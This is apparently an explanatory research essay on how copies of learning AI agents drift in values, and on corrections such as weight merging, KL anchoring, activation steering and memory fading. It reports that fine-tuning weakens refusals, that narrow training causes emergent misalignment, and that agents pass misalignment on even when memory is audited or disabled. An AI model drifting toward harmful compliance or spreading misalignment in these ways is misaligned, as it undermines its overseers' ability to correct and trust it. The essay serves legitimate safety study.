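An operator with a single agent, or a single population on one store, has only one history to study. A random walk is easily mistaken for a trend because every step permanently shifts the score. The score on day 400 includes every step up to day 300, so the correlation between the scores on those two days is √(300/400), or 0.87. About 41% of random walks spend at least nine tenths of the time on one side of their starting point. A straight line fitted to a random walk accounts for 60% of its expected squared variation around its own average, however long the series is.

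Palaeontologists face this problem with fossils because they can trace a trait through layers of rock but cannot rerun evolution. They used to rely on argument, and experts interpreted the same data in opposite ways. Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* describes a statistical alternative and a 2007 study that applied it to 251 series from 53 lineages, including molluscs, mammals and microscopic sea creatures.

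The study compared three models of each series:

- A trend is a random walk whose steps have a non-zero average. It has two adjustable numbers, the average step and the variance of the steps.
- An unbiased random walk has an average step of zero, which leaves only the variance to adjust.
- Stasis means random fluctuation around a fixed level. It has two adjustable numbers, the level and the size of the fluctuations.

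For each model, a computer finds the values that make the observed data most probable. A model with more adjustable numbers always has an advantage in this contest, so Hunt uses a score that charges for them:

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and K is the number of adjustable parameters. The model with the lowest score is selected. Hunt prefers a version with an extra correction for short series.

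The random walk was the best model for 49% of the series (about 123), stasis for 46% (about 115) and the trend for only 5% (about 13). Later, larger surveys have also found that sustained trends are uncommon.

Hunt's trilobite example shows that competing models can fit the same data almost equally well. The original researchers saw a burst of change in the number of rings along the trilobite's body, but a later reviewer cited the same data as an example of gradual change. Hunt added a fourth model, with two periods of stasis separated by a jump.

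| Model | Score (lower is better) | Relative support |
|---|---|---|
| Stasis, jump, stasis | 7.42 | 50.5% |
| Random walk | 8.01 | 37.5% |
| Trend | 10.31 | 11.9% |
| Stasis | 49.48 | 0.0% |

Each model's support figure is e to the power of minus half its gap from the best score, scaled so that the figures add up to 100%. The data rule out plain stasis but don't clearly distinguish a jump from a random walk. An operator who saw only ChatGPT's average behaviour in spring 2025 might have had the same difficulty, at least until OpenAI published the dates.

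The low count for trends doesn't prove that steady pressure is rare. Some of the series had only six samples, and a weak push is hard to detect in a short record. The trend model also assumes a constant speed. Hunt describes a fossil stickleback fish that other evidence suggested was evolving less armour under natural selection, although numerous tests had found no directional change. When Hunt and colleagues fitted a model in which selection pulls the fish towards a new resting point, it beat the random walk with more than 99% of the support. Agents with a shared leaning would also move quickly at first and then level off, so the retailer should include this kind of model when it analyses its monthly means.

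Measurement noise causes further trouble. Ergon found that the method often fails to handle sampling error correctly in practice, although Hunt's slides list this among its advantages. In 1,000 simulated series with realistic measurement errors, the estimated variance of the steps was negative 397 times. A negative variance is impossible, so the analyst has to set it to zero, and the model then treats the history as a perfectly steady trend plus measurement error. The same happened with all four real datasets Ergon examined.

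A retailer with noisy tests could also mistake a wandering mean for a definite trend. Unlike palaeontologists, it can retest the same agents until the noise is small.

### Failing together and drifting together

There is much stronger evidence that copies of one model fail on the same tasks than that they drift together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports on 18,000 missions. When two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where either failed. Once the models differed, it made no further difference whether they came from different vendors.

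Agents that fail on the same missions have not necessarily drifted together, because drift is a change over time. Two frozen copies that fail on the same hard missions today will fail on them again next year without having drifted. To measure shared drift, a tester would let the agents learn for a while, repeat the missions, subtract the saved copy's result on each one, and check whether the remaining changes helped or hurt the same agents.

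The task itself can cause shared failures, even among different models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write programs to the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed a first check, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

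A vague refund policy would have the same effect on the retailer's copies from the first day. The saved copy would make the same mistakes, so comparing the copies with it would correctly show no drift.

Voting fails against a large common push, as the drift model showed, but it can still help somewhat when errors are only correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures.

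### Testing the whole course of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the paths that learning agents take, as well as the released version. Before release, an evaluator would put many copies through long series of simulated sessions. Some sessions would be scripted, some would involve simulated users who react to the agent, and some would let the agent choose its next task. At intervals, the evaluator would switch off learning and measure the agent's capabilities and propensities.

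These records would show which behaviours the agent can develop and how often ordinary use leads to them. The operator could also use them to train a monitor that predicts an agent's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs. Testing every deployed agent after every change is impractical when each one learns from its own user, so the operator would use the monitor's predictions to identify which agents need attention.

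Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts. The second is that agents may have several states they can settle into, and simulated sessions might never lead to the bad ones. One example is enough to prove that either problem exists, but no number of safe runs can rule it out.

Both obstacles would show up in a population of copies, though the mean and the spread alone might not reveal them. Under chaos, the spread would grow much faster than t at first. With two resting points, the copies would form two clusters. If half the retailer's copies paid refunds in 10% of cases and half in 60%, the mean would be 35%, but no copy would pay refunds at that rate. The retailer should therefore also look at the full set of scores.

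Developers could also make learning easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make two copies of an agent more alike when they have the same experiences, limits on how much experience an agent can accumulate, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor's predictions become too uncertain. These update rules would reduce independent drift, but an influence common to all the agents could still move the whole population to a new equilibrium.

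Oxford AIGI proposes measures for regulators, including logs of what a model has learned and a limit on how far it may move from its tested state before it needs retesting. Regulators would need to specify whether the limit applies to each agent or to the population. With σ = 1 and no push, about a third of the copies would be over a 5-point limit for individual agents on day 25. If the same limit applied to the mean of 100 agents, chance alone would almost never trigger it in the first year, while a push of 0.1 points a day would move the mean to the limit around day 50.

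## Tests of averaging, anchoring and clearing memory

Researchers have tried merging, anchoring and memory controls on real language models, but mostly to repair a single model that had become less safe after further training. These trials are fair evidence of whether a correction can restore a lost behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how it would affect a population.

### Training apart, then averaging

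Federated averaging is a common way to train many copies of a model on data that stays where it is, for instance on customers' phones. Each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the same weights to every copy.
2. Each copy trains on its own data for H steps.
3. The copies send back their new weights, but not their data.
4. The server averages the weights, usually counting copies with more data more heavily, and starts the next round from the result.

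Local gradient descent follows the same cycle, usually inside one data centre. The machines there can share a pool of data, and they average only occasionally to reduce communication. The retailer's re-aggregation works in much the same way.

Suppose the refund score is a single weight. Each step of training on copy i's data closes a fraction p_i of the gap between the weight and a target a_i, with some random error from the choice of training examples. If every copy has the same target and the same p, the copies differ only by their random errors. Averaging then removes most of the random error and none of the movement towards the target, as in the drift model.

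If the copies have different targets, the merged weight settles where their movements over one round cancel out:

w* = Σ f_i a_i / Σ f_i, where f_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^H

Suppose half the retailer's copies serve customers who strongly reward refunds (target 30, p = 0.1), and half serve customers who mildly prefer the existing policy (target 0, p = 0.01).

| Steps between merges | Where the merged score settles |
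|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 18.4 |
| No merging (average of the separate copies) | 15 |

Frequent merging favours whichever customers push hardest, and merging less often gives the two groups more equal influence. No merging schedule brings the score back to 0, even though every merge makes the copies identical.

Evidence from real models that averaging cancels noise is limited. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averaged the weights of models trained on different rewards, and the averaged model sometimes beat a model trained on the combined rewards. The researchers speculate, without a measurement of spread, that averaging reduced the variance from training.

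### One model, five jobs

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring a small drifting population. They fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data and compared each fine-tuned model's average refusal rate on seven tests with that of its original. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less than their originals. Two of the original models were fine-tuned on all five kinds of data, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

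| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 |
| Code | −29.2 | −64.5 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 |
| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 |
| Average | −24.8 | −33.2 |
| Standard deviation between copies | 14 | 23 |

Each column is in effect five copies of one saved model, each trained separately on a different job. Shao and colleagues did not make this comparison. The model refused less often after learning any of the jobs, but the size of the drop varied widely, so the pattern looks like a common push that affected some copies more than others.

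If a merged model scored exactly the average of its parents, merging the five larger copies would remove the 14-point scatter and leave the 25-point loss. Seth and colleagues did not merge them. They also trained each version only once, so nobody can tell how much of the scatter comes from the data and how much from chance.

### Merging with the saved copy

The merging trials that recover safety mostly do something different from re-aggregation. They blend a drifted model with a trusted one, often its own saved copy. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the simplest recipe:

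merged weights = (1 − λ) × saved weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

Setting λ = 0 gives a full reset, and setting λ = 1 changes nothing. Values in between give a single partial pull with k = 1 − λ.

Farn and colleagues tested merging fine-tuned models with the saved model, using three models and four jobs: reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more harmful requests in every case. Merging often brought compliance back near the saved model's level while keeping the new skill, and sometimes improved the skill. Merging therefore removed much of a shared drift, as the drift model predicts for a pull towards the saved copy. Farn and colleagues trained each version three times with different random seeds but report only the average, so their results don't show how much the runs drifted independently.

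Seth and colleagues report results for a related repair called task arithmetic. They gave a model extra safety training, subtracted its weights before that training from its weights after it, and added the difference to the drifted model. Unlike averaging, this deliberately pushes against the drift. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model and training data | Saved copy | After fine-tuning | After the repair |
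|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% |

The repair recovered between 68% and 84% of the three large losses. After mathematics training, however, the model had lost only 2.8 points, and the repair left it 16.4 points above the saved copy, nearly six times as far from that copy as before. Some operators would welcome the extra refusals, but Seth and colleagues warn that their score does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones.

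A general repair can also fail to restore the value that matters. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%. The repair raised it to 93.5%. Fine-tuning also increased the share of responses that used traits such as sex or religion as justifications, from 66.7% to 95.8% on a separate set of fair-lending prompts, and the repair lowered that share only to 91.7%. (The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test may have had just 24 prompts.) A retailer could likewise restore its agents' refusals of dangerous requests without changing how they handle refunds.

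Other methods edit less of the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) blends only selected layers with a model tuned for safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction that governs refusal in the saved model and writes it into the fine-tuned weights. It reports that this direction carries over between different fine-tuned versions of the same model. If that holds generally, an operator could compute one correction and apply it to every copy, at least for refusals.

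The result of averaging depends on how good the reference model is. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models back towards their base models. The merged models' scores on a toxicity safety test fell as the base model's share grew, and levelled off at around 43–60%. The paper argues that any such merged model must be at least as safe as the base model alone. That would follow if a merged model always behaved somewhere between its parents, but its behaviour can fall outside that range.

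### Why averaged weights may not give average values

Averaging the weights of two copies that behave identically can produce a copy that behaves differently, because a network's behaviour depends on its weights in combination. Suppose one step multiplies two weights, a and b. One copy has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 2, so both produce 1. Their average has a = b = 1.25, which produces about 1.56.

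The problem is smaller when copies start from one saved version and have not moved far, because over short distances behaviour changes almost in a straight line. For a value v that depends on one weight w, the merged copy's score is roughly

v(average w) ≈ average of v(w) − ½ × v″ × variance of w

where v″ measures how sharply the relationship curves. The error grows with the variance between copies, which is an argument for merging early.

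The curvature can help the operator. In the earlier example with 100 values, merging copies that had scattered beyond the edge of the safety basin would produce an agent well inside it. That agent would refuse harmful requests even though hardly any of the copies did. If the copies shared a drift large enough to leave the basin, their average would be outside it too.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports less success with reward models, which score other models' answers. The researchers moved fine-tuned weights part of the way back to their starting point. For a Llama model on one dataset, keeping 75% of the change helped somewhat, but keeping less made performance substantially worse on both familiar and new data. Because performance didn't change in proportion to the weights, an operator shouldn't assume that halving the change in the weights halves the drift, and should test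 several blends.

### Anchoring a model to a reference

The corrections so far act after a model has drifted. Developers can also hold it back during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL(current model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. For a single choice that the reference makes with probability q and the current model with probability p, it is

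p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the reference pays a forbidden refund 10% of the time, a model that pays it 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.044, and one that pays it 30% of the time has a divergence of 0.154. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the penalty is large when the new model gives high probability to answers that had low probability under the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that for small changes the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Its pull is therefore proportional to the distance, much like the partial pull in the drift model.

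It also leaves a lasting offset. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for the model that maximises the objective. Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a refund earns one more unit of reward than a refusal, and the reference gives refunds 10% of the time. The refund rate that maximises the objective is then 15.5% with β = 2, 23% with β = 1 and 45% with β = 0.5.

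Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a penalty of this kind while deliberately fine-tuning models on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The penalty was quite effective at preventing this, but it also hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's, because the penalty applies to any change, good or bad.

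The penalty may protect a model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty, much as a push resumes after a reset. The best method overall in Kaczér and colleagues' own comparison counters the push directly, as task arithmetic does. It mixes in safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did.

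### When the reference moves too

Anchoring can conflict with learning in long training runs. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a small reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours. As the model improved, the penalty for moving away from the reference model came to dominate the objective and progress slowed. At least three times over eight runs, the team replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimiser, which keeps track of past adjustments. This let training continue after a sharp fall in coding scores, and the final model beat the original by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

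The same practice would let small offsets in values add up. Take the refund example with β = 2, and suppose each round of training reaches its best refund rate before the reference changes. The rate rises from 10% to 15.5%, then 23%, 33% and 45%, and reaches 86% after eight rounds, although each version is close to the one before it. Liu, Diao and colleagues rewarded correct answers to checkable problems and tested skills, so their results don't demonstrate such drift in values, though their procedure would permit it.

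Some methods move the reference more often. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some variants use the current model as the reference. Its comparison runs penalised the model for moving away from the snapshot that had just generated the training answers, which limits the size of each update but not the total distance the model moves. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the model's past versions as the reference.

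The next table shows how much the choice of reference matters in the drift model, with the pull fixed at k = 0.1 and the push at μ = 0.1. If a moving reference closes a fraction a of its gap to the current agents each day, the agents eventually move at a steady speed of aμ/(k + a).

| Reference | Population mean on day 400 |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, never replaced | 1.0 |
| Replaced every 100 days | 4.0 |
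| Moving average, a = 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Replaced every 25 days | 14.9 |
| Moving average, a = 0.1 | 20 |
| Replaced every day | 40 |

A developer who needs a moving reference for the sake of learning can still test each version against the original saved copy.

### Holding agents to stored descriptions

An operator can also anchor agents while they work, without training them. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More: Spectral Locking for Long-Horizon Open-Weight Multi-Agent AI*, did this with teams of ten or twelve agents. (The title resembles that of the conversation study by Dongre and colleagues, but the work is separate.)

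Each agent has descriptions of its task, its role and the current state of the team's work. The method passes these descriptions through the model and records the directions they produce in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between input and output). As the agent writes, the method amplifies activity along those directions by up to 15%. The role directions stay fixed through a conversation, but the state directions change as the work proceeds, and old ones lose half their influence in about 14 turns.

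On a test of long-term memory, a twelve-agent team using the method scored 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for the best rival. A separate model judged that the agents kept to their roles 93.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best rival. Steering accounts for only part of the lead on memory, since the same system scored 52.1% without it. Steering with only one or two of the three descriptions scored between 46.8% and 51.6%, which is worse than no steering.

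The researchers also measured drift by comparing an agent's internal activity with the anchor directions. Their method raised the similarity by 0.31, compared with 0.06 for the best alternative. They caution that the measurement and the correction use the same anchors, so the two "are not independent by design". Some of the rise is therefore automatic, just as a retailer that trained its agents on the monthly refund test would see better results on that test.

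Pramanik and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, steering along random directions scored only 47.8% on the memory test. In the second, erasing the anchor directions lowered performance by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random ones. The anchor directions clearly affect performance, but the checks don't establish that closeness to them is a fair measure of drift. The separate judge's ratings are better evidence of that.

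In this trial, drift meant an agent's departure from its task, role or up-to-date information within a conversation of at most 200 turns. The models' weights never changed, and the results do not separate independent drift from common drift. A fixed role description should counter both. The state directions are less reliable because the method updates them from the agents' own activity, so a mistake shared by the whole team could become part of the anchor.

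### Checking and clearing memory

For agents that learn through stored notes, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a framework called SSGM. Before an agent can make a new memory permanent, the system checks it for consistency, applies rules about who may read it, and anchors it to a record that the agent does not rewrite. That record would serve as a fixed reference for facts, as the saved copy does for behaviour. It should catch errors caused by repeated summarising, even when all the agents share them. The paper presents SSGM as a conceptual architecture and supports it with formal analysis, not a trial on working agents.

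Checking memories for accuracy would probably miss much of the drift in earlier experiments. The memories that weakened refusals in Zhao and colleagues' study were harmless records of completed tasks, and a note that customers praise refunds may be true.

SSGM also lets memories fade. A memory that nobody has retrieved for a time t keeps a relevance of

exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets how long memories last and κ sets the shape of the decline. The system removes or archives a memory whose relevance falls below a threshold. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that goes unused for 90 days falls to 5%, while one that an agent retrieves every day stays near 97%. Fading would therefore clear away many notes about one-off accidents, which cause independent drift. It would keep the notes that a steady push makes useful every day.

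Cutting off memory does not fully reset agents either. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), auditing or disabling memory did not stop everything that earlier agents had tried to pass on.

### The trials nobody has run

No published trial appears to apply both resets and averaging to the same drifting population. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a full reset of a deployed model, but its copies were identical, so averaging them would have changed nothing. Each merging trial corrected a model only once, so these trials can't show whether drift returns when learning resumes.

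A first test would take little work, because researchers have already trained suitable models. Farn and colleagues had three versions of each model that differed only in their random seeds, and Seth and colleagues had five versions of one model with different jobs. Researchers could merge the versions in each set, merge them again with the saved copy included, and compare the results on the same harmful requests. If the drift model is right, merging the three versions without the saved copy should produce a model that still complies with more harmful requests than the saved copy does. If the merged model is nearly as safe as the saved copy, much of what looks like common drift would be scatter in many directions, and averaging would be far more useful than the drift model suggests.

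A fuller trial would start several dozen copies from one saved version and let them learn from simulated customers. Some copies would keep private notes and others would use a shared store. The experimenters would randomly assign groups to resets, merging, a partial pull back toward the saved version, or no correction, and continue for several rounds. They would need to record each copy's score before and after every correction, and how much useful skill it lost.
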